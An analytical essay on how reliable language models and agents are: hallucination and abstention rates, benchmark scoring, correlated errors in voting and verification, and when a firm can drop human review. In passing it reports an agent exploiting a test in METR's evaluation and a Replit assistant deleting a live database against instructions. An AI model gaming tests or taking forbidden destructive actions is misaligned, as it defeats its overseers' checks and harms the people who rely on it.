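Questions about facts are different because a model can reasonably answer "I don't know". Each response is right, wrong or an abstention, and the three shares (accuracy, error rate and abstention rate) add up to 100%. Some tests have a fourth group for partial answers.

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions and gets 40 right and 10 wrong, declining the other 50. Its successor attempts 40 of those 50 and gets 15 of them right. The new model has 55 right answers, 35 wrong ones and 10 declined, so its accuracy rose by 15 points and its error rate by 25. If the developer published only the accuracy, the model would appear to have improved, even though a user who can't check the answers would get 3.5 times as many wrong ones.

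OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini (the test report a developer publishes with a model) gives results on PersonQA, a set of questions on publicly known facts about people. The older model o1 got 47% right and invented facts in 16% of cases, while o3 got 59% right but invented facts about twice as often, in 33% of cases. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall. If both figures are shares of all questions, o1 gave no definite answer to about 37% of them and o3 to 8%. The smaller o4-mini did worse on both measures, getting 36% right and inventing facts in 48% of cases.

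### Invented facts after o3

OpenAI's later system cards report fewer hallucinations, the term researchers use for confident false statements. In its August 2025 card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported that the reasoning version produced 78% fewer responses with a major factual error than o3 did. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 shows that the share of responses with a major error rose from 7.3% for GPT-5 to 8.8% for GPT-5.1, then fell to 5.8% for GPT-5.2, all in their reasoning versions.

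OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. The test reused conversations in which users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. OpenAI warns that error rates in these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use, so the rates are useful only for comparing the two models. The gains were largest at the lowest reasoning settings, so longer reasoning can't be the main cause.

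Developers choose the prompts and the grader for such tests, and both change from card to card, so an independent test gives a steadier comparison. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* has 6,000 questions that a language model wrote from authoritative sources, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model loses points for answering wrongly but not for declining to answer.

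The test's "hallucination rate" has a narrower meaning than its name suggests:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + declined)

GPT-5.5 had a rate of 86% in April 2026. Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato* concluded that the model makes up an answer in 86 of every 100 cases where it doesn't know, which is roughly what the rate measures. The rate is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right and gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining 43%, or 37% of all questions.

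The table applies the same arithmetic to other models. Artificial Analysis publishes some of these figures. The rest are calculated from those and may be off by a point or two, or slightly more for the hallucination rates.

| Model and date of scores | Version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Nov. 2025) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
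| GPT-5.5 (Apr. 2026) | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Apr. 2026) | 1 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Aug. 2026) | 1 | 61% | 24% | 15% | 62% | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Sept. 2026) | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Nov. 2026) | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Nov. 2026) | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Scores on the first version of the test rose quickly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the test in November 2025, found only three models with a score above zero. A few days later Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that four of 40 models had a positive score. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored zero and ranked fifth. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led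 with 44 points. Its accuracy was no higher than 65%, so it got at most about 21% of the questions wrong, compared with 49% for GPT-5.

Between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, accuracy rose by about 15 points and wrong answers by about four, because the newer model declined to answer far less often. Opus 5 has the better net score, but someone who never checks the answers would receive slightly more wrong answers from it.

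Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. On v1.1, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 5% of the questions incorrectly, less than a quarter of Fable 5.1's share, but it also answered fewer correctly. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a hallucination rate of 4%, but its accuracy was at most about 48%, since it was not among the top three on net score.

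These are tests of memory. Search can supply facts that a model never learned, but it doesn't eliminate errors. HalluHard, a benchmark from early 2026, uses three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming, which makes it harder than a single question. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, web search cut the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from about 60% to about 30%. On the research questions, it cut invented references from 38.6% to 7%. Claims that the cited source did not support fell by a smaller proportion, from 83.9% to 29.5%. Reasoning had mixed effects. DeepSeek's reasoning model was no better than its ordinary one, and models that reasoned more wrote longer answers with more claims that could be false.

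### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to imitate text, would produce errors even if the text contained none. A model can learn spelling rules from patterns, but it has to remember a person's birthday, and it can still produce a plausible date when it has hardly seen the real one. When they asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, none gave the right title or year.

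Later training could teach a model to admit what it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right then has a higher expected score than declining to answer, so developers who train or select models for high scores on these tests end up with models that guess.

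Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t and charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

if it answers, and zero if it declines. Answering pays when the score is positive. Multiplying by (1 − t) turns that condition into p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So a model gains by answering only if its chance of being right is above the threshold. The penalty is one point at t = 0.5, three at 0.75 and nine at 0.9. With no penalty, t is zero and the model should always guess.

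In the earlier example, the new model attempted 40 extra questions and got 15 right, a success rate of 37.5%. Those attempts raise its total if t is below 0.375 and lower it if t is higher. Artificial Analysis deducts one point for a wrong answer, which is equivalent to setting t at 0.5.

The choice of threshold can reverse a ranking. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 beats Gemini 4 Carbon by 68 to 59. At t = 0.9, Carbon would still score about 17, while Fable 5.1 would fall to about −130. The two are level when a wrong answer costs about half as much as a right one is worth. (This takes their answers as given. A model told about a larger penalty might decline more often.)

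One objection is that the rule assumes the model can estimate its own chance of being right. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence often separates successes from failures poorly. If a model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers, a confidence threshold makes it answer every question or none. Better grading would still give developers a reason to improve models' confidence estimates, but the penalty alone can't make those estimates accurate.

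Another objection is that changing benchmarks would leave commercial pressure to guess in place. Carbon declined or only partly answered more than a third of the questions, and many customers may prefer a product that always replies. This objection seems right for casual use, where a wrong answer does little harm, but it is weaker for firms that want unsupervised use, since they pay for the mistakes.

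A more technical objection concerns how the theory defines "hallucination". *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala treats a fact as whatever the source documents could contain, regardless of whether it is true. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. This limits what the earlier theorems prove about false statements, but it doesn't affect the grading argument, which needs only an answer key.

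The results since late 2025 fit the argument but don't prove it. Scores on a test that penalises wrong answers rose quickly once the test existed, but the models also learned more facts, which raises the net score under any grading system. Carbon's lead is better evidence, because it comes from making few errors rather than from knowing the most.

### Questions that have no answer

A model should also decline to answer when the question is at fault, for instance when a word problem leaves out a number it needs. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets of questions that have unknown answers, rest on a false premise, leave out essential details, ask for a subjective opinion or rely on outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at declining than smaller ones.

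Training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average. Abstention also declined in mathematics and science, the fields in which developers train reasoning models most directly. A likely reason is that such training rewards a model for reaching the stored answer, and nearly every training problem has one, so the model gets very little practice at identifying questions that have no answer. If this is the reason, training has the same problem as grading.

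*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) adds that reasoning models have some internal sign that a problem can't be solved, yet still fail to decline to answer. If so, further training should be able to build on this partial ability to recognise unanswerable questions. The paper proposes a method that improves abstention.

Later results suggest that models can reason and still abstain. The lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience in April 2026 was 17%, which Artificial Analysis measured for Grok 4.20 in reasoning mode. OpenAI also gave its models tasks that needed web search without providing the search tool. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. These results are not directly comparable with AbstentionBench, because they test gaps in knowledge and missing tools rather than questions with false premises.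 But the 24% figure describes models from mid-2025 and earlier, so it is not necessarily a fixed effect of reasoning.

Abstention tests also contain faulty questions. SQuAD2.0, one of the sets that Vendrow and colleagues cleaned, deliberately includes questions that can't be answered from the passage. People wrote many of these by altering answerable ones, and some are nonsense, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" A model that answers a question like this has arguably not made an error.

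### Random and systematic errors

A model's errors can be systematic, like those of Agent A, which always failed the same kinds of request, or random, like those of Agent B. For numerical answers, statisticians separate the two with the formula

mean squared error = (average answer − true answer)² + variance of the answers

The first term is the squared bias, or systematic error, and the second is the variance, or random error. Suppose the true answer is 100. A model that always outputs 110 has a mean squared error of 100, all of it from bias. A model that outputs 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same mean squared error, but all of it comes from variance.

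In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this kind of decomposition to study whether very capable models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They measured error-incoherence, the share of the error that comes from variance, which is 0 for the first model in the example and 1 for the second. On every task and leading model they measured, failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments, and they concluded that making models larger is unlikely to remove the randomness by itself.

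The finding describes the make-up of the errors and doesn't show that longer reasoning causes more of them. For example, if reasoning cuts the squared bias from 80 to 10 and the variance from 20 to 10, the total error drops from 100 to 20, while incoherence (variance's share of the error) rises from 20% to 50%. Hard questions may also explain part of the pattern, since they lead to both long reasoning and unstable answers. Low variance doesn't make a model reliable either, because the model can consistently give the same wrong answer.

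Models still make systematic errors on easy questions. Vendrow and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small named the first event more than 85% of the time when asked which of two events happened second. Gemini 1.5 Pro even wrote that an event had happened earlier and then chose it anyway. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a partly random error, sometimes rounding up a division result that was already a whole number. For example, it answered 738 buses instead of 737. It made this error in 20% of problems whose answer was a prime number, and less often when the answer had many divisors.

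None of those four was a reasoning model, and newer models may well avoid both mistakes. The difference between the mistakes still matters for testing, because asking the bus question several times would probably produce both 737 and 738, and a user would see from the disagreement that something was wrong. Repeating the question about the two events would usually produce the same wrong answer, so only someone who knew the right answer could catch the mistake.

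## Getting dependable results from a model that errs

A system can be more reliable than the model inside it by comparing several answers, checking each output, splitting the work into small steps or passing difficult cases to a person. How much these methods help depends mostly on whether the second answer or check fails in the same cases as the first answer.

### Voting

In a vote, the system puts the same question to several models, or several times to one model, and takes the most common answer. If each of three answers is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two are right with probability

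0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

The error rate drops from 10% to 2.8%, and five answers would bring it down to 0.9%.

Now suppose that half of the errors come from a cause that affects all three answers, such as an ambiguous word in the question. All three are then wrong in 5% of cases. In the other 95%, each answer still has a 5.3% chance of being wrong independently, and the majority is right 99.2% of the time. The overall success rate is 0.95 × 0.992, or about 94%. Adding more answers to the vote hardly helps, because the shared errors limit the success rate to 95%.

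Generating three answers takes three times as much computation as generating one. Generating them at the same time adds little delay, since the system only has to wait for the slowest. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, such as totals, which match exactly when they are correct. A program can't count matching votes for research plans, because even two good plans will differ.

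### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. Models may choose the same wrong option because it is tempting, without any link between them, but shared errors make a vote among models less reliable whatever the cause.

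Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three leading models from different companies. On 400 pairs of responses, each model picked the better one 91–93% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 93.3% of the time. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.56, where 0 means independence and 1 means they always err together. The correlation in the worked example with a shared cause is lower, at 0.47, so its assumption that half of all errors are shared is not pessimistic.

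A panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For these three models that is 1.4. However many judges joined the panel, the number would stay below 1/ρ, or 1.8, if the correlation remained the same. Hossain and colleagues warn that the formula describes lost information and does not predict how accurate a vote will be.

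Buying from several companies did not make errors less correlated, since the correlation was about the same among leading models from different companies (0.42) as among Google's Gemini models (0.40). Errors of leading models were only weakly correlated with those of small open-weight models (0.07), and adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. Part of that gain may come from having an odd number of voters, because ties counted as wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each still more accurate alone than the larger panel.

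Faulty labels probably inflate these correlations. If three judges are right and the label is wrong, the test records three errors at once. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation, but they used small models that were wrong in more than a third of cases. For judges with a recorded error rate of 8%, a few faulty labels in every hundred could explain much of the correlation.

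Asking one model repeatedly can be even less useful. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 models approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions and programs. They estimated the latent correlation, which describes the models' underlying tendency to err and is usually higher than the correlation of the recorded errors. For repeated samples from one model, the median was 1.00, and a vote of three brought almost no gain. For open-weight models from different families, the average was about 0.6. In Li and Hai's simplest model, even an unlimited number of voters leaves an error rate of

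Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where p is each voter's accuracy, ρ is the latent correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p at 90% and ρ at 0.6, the result is 4.9%, so about half of the errors survive.

### When a vote does worse than its best member

Voting can also reduce accuracy, because weak models may outvote a strong one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote can't select a correct answer that only a few models give. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of 17 models that answer questions about pictures, found that voting beat the best model by only 0.4 percentage points. On some questions, several models from one family made the same mistake and outvoted the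 best model's correct answer.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested all 455 possible groups of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, a vote among the three scored 10 percentage points below the group's best member on hard questions and two points below on easier ones. When the three models were about equally accurate, their vote beat a vote among three samples from the best model by an average of 2.7 points. A firm should therefore compare any vote with its best single model on its own cases before paying for the extra answers.

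Choosing among several models' answers can't help when all of them are wrong. According to Chen, all 67 models in a larger pool failed the same 17 of 330 competition-style mathematics problems, so no vote among them could score above 94.8%. The best single model scored only 83.6%, which is low for 2026, so the automatic grader may have rejected some correct answers. When Chen asked 79 science questions as multiple choice, at least one model got each of them right, but when he removed the options, no model answered ten of them correctly. Multiple-choice tests can hide such shared failures because, with enough models, one will probably guess correctly.

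A simple majority is also the wrong rule when one kind of mistake costs more than the other. A firm that loses more by paying a false refund than by delaying a genuine one could require four approvals out of five. In Li and Hai's tests on new cases, setting the threshold based on these costs reduced losses by 13% compared with a majority vote. Also allowing for correlated errors brought the reduction to 16%.

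### Checking the output

A verifier is a program, model or person that accepts or rejects an output. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and the verifier accepts 95% of its right outputs and 10% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, the verifier accepts 855 right ones and 10 wrong ones. About 1.2% of the accepted outputs are wrong, and the system rejects 13.5% of cases, a third of which were right. In general,

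error rate among accepted outputs = (1 − p)f / (pa + (1 − p)f)

where p is the model's success rate, a is the share of right outputs that the verifier accepts, and f is the share of wrong ones. If the verifier misses half of the wrong outputs because it makes the same mistakes as the model, f is 0.5 and the error rate among accepted outputs is 5.5%.

The system can retry the rejected cases. If the model's failures are random, retrying until the verifier accepts an output takes about 16% more runs and leaves the error rate at 1.2%. But if the model always fails on the same tenth of cases, as Agent A does, every retry is another chance for a wrong output to be accepted. If the verifier judges each attempt independently, 2.9% of accepted outputs are wrong with up to three attempts per case, and 10% are wrong with unlimited attempts, the same as without a verifier. A firm should therefore limit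 retries and pass the remaining cases to a person.

Tests and proofs usually help more than a second model's opinion because the model's misunderstandings don't affect them. The review *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, November 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange toy blocks. Its first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems. When GPT-4 criticised and revised its own plans, 45 of the resulting plans were invalid. It accepted 38 of these, which made up 41% of all the plans it accepted. When a program checked the plans against the rules and reported the faults to GPT-4 for revision, 88 of 100 ended up valid. The other 12 never passed the check, so a robot would not have carried them out.

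Current models are probably much better judges than GPT-4 was, but they can still misread a problem in the same way as the model they are checking. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because the judges accepted wrong answers they would also have given.

Automated checks also have limits. A test suite catches any error that shows up on the inputs it tests, whatever the cause, but misses errors that appear only on other inputs. A proof can cover every input, but it establishes only the statement someone wrote down, which may differ from what the user wanted. An agent may also exploit a test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's evaluation.

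Verification helps least with work that no program can check, because the verifier has to be a person, who is slow and expensive, or another model, which may make the same mistakes as the first. Models also need more checking on such work, since METR's newer tests suggest they are weaker at it.

Running tests usually takes little work compared with writing the program. Having a model check an answer can take as much work as generating another one, and a formal proof may take far more because someone first has to state the requirement precisely. All of these checks add delay because they can't start until there is an output.

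### A million steps without an error

Splitting a task into very small steps makes both voting and checking easier. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. Under the qⁿ model, an AI that makes one error per thousand moves has practically no chance of finishing without an error.

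Their system, MAKER, uses a separate call to the model for each move. The model receives the rules, a procedure for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position, and it returns the next move and the resulting position. A program discards any response that is badly formatted or too long, since such responses are more often wrong. MAKER keeps collecting answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

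1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If p is 99.9%, a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of completing all the moves without an error. A lead of three cuts the chance of an error at any one step to about one in a billion and raises the chance of a perfect run to 99.9%. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per step.

MAKER got every move right using a lead of three and a small, inexpensive model, GPT-4.1 mini. It needed at least three calls per move, or more than three million in total. The votes on one move can run in parallel, but each move depends on the position left by the previous one, so the run still takes more than a million sequential rounds.

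This was a single run, on a task that suits the method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the procedure, so the model never had to plan. They acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle too, but they wanted to test whether a model can follow instructions for a very long time. Every step was small and similar to the others, and a program could tell whether two answers matched. If each call had covered several moves, the model's answers would have agreed less often, and the cost of voting would have risen exponentially with the number of moves per call.

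The errors were also almost uncorrelated. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. But when Li and Hai asked one model the same questions repeatedly, they found that its errors were strongly correlated. The tasks probably explain the difference, because slips in following a clear procedure are largely random, while a model that misjudges a claim tends to misjudge it again.

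Even so, one of MAKER's million steps took 18 votes, because the model misread which disk was on top of a peg in many of its responses. The right answer was still the most common one. If the model had given the right answer only 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, voting would have lowered the chance of a correct result from 40% to 23%. The method therefore works only if, at every step, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one.

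Meyerson and colleagues also made an early attempt to have models split up the task themselves. This version solved all the test multiplication problems with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. These problems still have a single correct answer that is easy to compare, unlike much office work.

### The Six Sigma Agent

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) claim similar results for office work, including checking invoices, routing support tickets and finding clauses in contracts. They work for Lyzr, a company that sells AI agents. Their system splits a task into small actions, collects five answers to each from several cheap models and groups answers with similar meanings. If the vote is close, it can collect up to eight more answers. They report that a system built from models with a 5% error rate made 3.4 errors per million actions.

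That number appears to be a calculation rather than a count of actual errors. The paper's appendix states that the error rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", which assumes independent errors. For 13 votes, the formula gives about 1.0, not 3.4. The 3.4 figure is the Six Sigma quality target, from which the system takes its name.

The assumption of independence matters far more than this slip. Patel and colleagues report an error correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families, and they give a formula for the highest error rate that such a correlation allows:

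(1 − ρ) × error rate with independent votes + ρ × p

If a single model's error rate p is 5% and ρ is 0.08, the limit is about 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. That is about a twelfth of the single model's error rate, but more than a thousand times the headline figure of 3.4 per million. Patel and colleagues say that the system could tolerate a correlation of 0.99, but by their formula, the correlation must be below about 0.00005 to guarantee 3.4 errors per million with 13 votes.

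Patel and colleagues report that collecting five answers in parallel made the system 47% slower than a single call. They also report that it cost 80% less than using an expensive model, because the models that vote are cheap. Both figures are plausible, but a firm would have to grade a large sample of its own cases to find out how many errors remain.

### Abstention and escalation

A system can also pass some cases to a person or a stronger model. This lowers its error rate on the rest only if it can identify which answers are likely to be wrong.

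Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong, and the firm can afford to have someone else take 200 of them. The system flags the 200 cases in which the model is least confident. With a simple flag like this, discrimination (the chance that a success ranks above a failure, with ties counting as half) is

½ + (share of failures flagged − share of successes flagged) / 2

| Discrimination | Failures among the 200 flagged cases | Error rate in the other 800 |
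|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (random) | 20 | 10% |
| 0.72 | 60 | 5% |
| 0.83 | 80 | 2.5% |
| 0.94 | 100 | 0% |

GPT-5.5's discrimination on τ-bench was 0.72. At that level, sending a fifth of the cases to review halves the error rate among the rest, which is useful but far from enough for a firm that needs 1%. Flagging more cases would not help in this example, because the flag doesn't rank the remaining 800. Finer confidence scores might allow further gains. If discrimination is no better than chance, the firm pays for 200 reviews without lowering the error rate among the other cases.

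A system can treat disagreement between models, instead of their stated confidence, as a warning that an answer may be wrong. Suppose it uses the earlier three models, each right 90% of the time, and acts only when all three agree. If their errors are independent, the system handles 73% of cases and gets only about 0.1% of those wrong. If half of the errors have a shared cause, it handles 86% of cases but gets 5.8% of those wrong, which is no better than a majority vote. Requiring agreement gives the least protection against errors that all the models share.

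Passing cases to a stronger model follows the same logic. Chen combined a cheap model that was right 75% of the time with an expensive one that was right 92% of the time. The system asked the cheap model five times and called the expensive one if the answers disagreed too much. When this disagreement signal had a discrimination of 0.90, the system was 12 percentage points more accurate than choosing between the models at random for the same cost. When Chen added noise to the signal until its discrimination was close to 0.5, the advantage shrank to about one point.

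The operator pays for the expensive model only in the cases escalated to it, but those cases take longer because the two models run one after the other. Escalating to a person adds far more delay, and the cost of human review often decides whether escalation is worthwhile.

Some methods set the threshold so that the risk stays within a chosen limit. Samani and Atkeson describe KnowNo, a robot planner that scores several possible actions. Its designers use examples with known answers to find a cutoff that the right action's score meets in, say, 95% of cases. If only one action meets the cutoff, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the user. When the scores do a poor job of separating right actions from wrong ones, several actions meet the cutoff more often, so the robot has to ask more questions to stay within the limit. The guarantee assumes that new requests resemble the examples.

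### A reliability figure for each role

One model may have several roles in a system, and a single success rate can't describe all of them. In the toy-block experiment, GPT-4 was a mediocre planner but a terrible judge. Samani and Atkeson identify eight roles and propose what to measure for each.

| Role of the model | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Writes a goal or specification | Omissions and contradictions compared with the requirements |
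| Proposes candidates, such as designs | How many are good, and how varied they are |
| Guides a search | How often its suggestions improve on the best result so far |
| Predicts outcomes | The size of its errors, and the calibration of its probabilities |
| Judges outputs | How often it accepts bad ones and rejects good ones |
| Chooses actions or plans | The share of its plans that are valid |
| Assigns work to other models | How often it picks a model that gives the best result |
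| Controls a machine | The chance of failure per command |

Measuring the model itself requires recording each output before anything else changes it. In the experiment, the planner succeeded 40% of the time on its own and 88% of the time with the checking program. A firm that recorded only the 88% would greatly overestimate what the model could do without the program.

Choosing a suitable role for a model can matter as much as choosing a good model. Samani and Atkeson cite a simulated robot that searched for household objects. When a statistical method combined the robot's observations with a language model's knowledge of where people usually keep things, that knowledge helped cut planning and execution time by 63%. When the language model updated the location estimates directly, the robot failed in three of five trials. Five trials is a very small sample, but the example suggests giving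 a fallible model a job in which other evidence can correct it.

These measurements go out of date if the system stops collecting them. A firm that stops checking a planner because its plans were nearly always valid won't notice if a model update makes them worse. Samani and Atkeson therefore recommend continuing to check a random sample. They also warn against using one model's approval as the reference for another, since shared errors would make both look better than they are. There is still limited evidence that adjusting a system in this way improves its results, and much of it comes from simulations and optimisation problems rather than office work.

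## When human review can be dropped

A firm can stop reviewing an agent's work once the errors that reviewers would catch cost less than the reviews. Let p be the agent's success rate, c the cost of a review, d the share of errors the reviewer catches, L the loss from an uncaught error and r the cost of repairing a caught one. The average cost of a case is then

without review: (1 − p)L

with review: c + (1 − p)[d·r + (1 − d)L]

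Review adds c to every case and saves L − r on every error it catches, so dropping it saves money when

(1 − p) · d · (L − r) < c

Suppose a review costs $10 and catches 80% of errors, a repair costs $20, and an uncaught error costs $500. Catching an error therefore saves $480, and dropping review saves money if the error rate is below 10 / (0.8 × 480), or about 2.6%. At an error rate of 5%, a case costs $25 on average without review and $15.80 with it. At 2%, it costs $10 without review and $12.32 with it. If an uncaught error costs $50,000, the error rate must be below about 0.025%, or one in 4,000. The cost of a review should include any delay and the time wasted when a reviewer sends back good work.

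This rule only compares using an agent with and without review, and both may cost more than having a person do the work. With $50,000 at stake and a 95% success rate, review cuts the average cost of a case from $2,500 to about $511. But if a person could do the same work for $50 and make an error once in 1,000 cases, the average cost would be only $100.

A firm can also review only some of the cases. Solving the same inequality for L shows that a case needs review if an error in it would cost more than

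r + c / ((1 − p) · d)

For an agent that errs on 2% of refunds, this comes to $645. The firm could let the agent settle small refunds alone and send the large ones to a person.

### What a gain in reliability is worth

The table applies the rule to four jobs that differ only in the loss from an uncaught error.

| Loss from an uncaught error | Break-even error rate | At 90% success | At 95% success | At 99% success |
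|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 15.6% | no review | no review | no review |
| $200 | 6.9% | review | no review | no review |
| $500 | 2.6% | review | review | no review |
| $50,000 | 0.025% | review | review | review |

With an improvement from 90% to 95%, the firm can drop the reviewer from the $200 job, and the average cost of a case falls from $15.60 to $10. In the $500 job, the firm saves $5.80 a case because it has fewer errors to repair or absorb, but it still needs someone to read every case. Two firms can therefore correctly give opposite accounts of whether the same new model lets them drop human review.

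Removing the reviewer also removes a limit on how much work the agent can do. A reviewer who needs five minutes per case gets through fewer than 100 cases in an eight-hour day, however fast the agent is. This is one reason a small gain in reliability that makes review unnecessary can be worth more than a large gain that doesn't.

### Rare and irreversible losses

The rule uses the average loss, which is a poor guide if a few errors are disastrous. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 cases a year and gets 2% of them wrong. Of every 1,000 errors, 999 cost $100 each and one costs $400,000. The average loss per error is still about $500, so dropping review would save the firm about $23,000 a year on average. But without review, the firm would have an 18% chance of at least one $400,000 loss in any year. Review would cut that chance to about 4%, provided that reviewers catch the disastrous errors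 as often as the others. A large insurer could accept the higher risk, but a single $400,000 loss might put a small firm out of business.

The firm probably wouldn't know that it was gambling. In the other 82% of years, each error would cost $100, and judging by its own records, the firm would seem able to tolerate an error rate of 15.6%.

Errors can also come in batches. If a changed price list makes an agent issue ten wrong refunds a minute, it will issue 600 before someone stops it an hour later. The loss depends on how quickly the firm can switch the agent off. Monte Carlo's *Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI Agents* (2026) surveyed 260 engineers and managers at large organisations, and 36% of those who build agents said they couldn't disable or roll back a failing one within minutes. Monte Carlo sells monitoring software, so it has an interest in such findings.

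At the other extreme, if an error costs no more to fix later than immediately, L equals r and reviewing in advance saves nothing. Many engineering teams seem to follow this logic. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) describes a survey by Splunk, another monitoring company, of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals. Their agents commonly looked for the causes of faults, adjusted alerts and drafted instructions for handling incidents. Agents were least often used to write new code, and about a quarter of respondents never used them for it. Bad code can do lasting damage in a live system, while a bad alert setting takes a minute to reverse.

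When an action could cause irreversible harm, a firm may be better off blocking it than estimating the damage. Rabanser and colleagues recommend treating any decline in safety as a hard constraint. They cite an AI assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Removing the assistant's access to delete the database would have prevented this, however unreliable the assistant was.

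### Why coding assistants spread despite their errors

How often a coding assistant must be right depends on how quickly the programmer can check its suggestions. Suppose that writing a piece of code takes w minutes, checking a suggestion takes c minutes, and the programmer writes the code by hand if the suggestion is wrong. Using the assistant takes c + (1 − p)w minutes on average, which is less than w whenever

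p > c / w

If writing takes 30 minutes and checking takes five, the assistant saves time as long as it is right more than one time in six. At a 50% success rate, the average time falls from 30 minutes to 20. (This assumes that the programmer notices every error. Bugs that get past the check would raise the required rate.)

Programming suits this arrangement because automatic tests speed up checking and programmers can undo bad changes. So coding agents could spread while still failing often. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with coding-agent activity more than doubled after late 2025, and that users of its agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

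Checking is harder in other kinds of work. Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's time-horizon paper, says that tasks where reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. He doesn't explain how he got this number, but a simple example gives the same one. If nobody can check the work, the choice is between the agent and a person. Suppose the agent is $10 cheaper per case, an error costs $500, and the person never makes errors. The agent is then worth using only if its error rate is below 10/500, or 2%. The required success rate falls if the agent saves more money or the person makes more errors.

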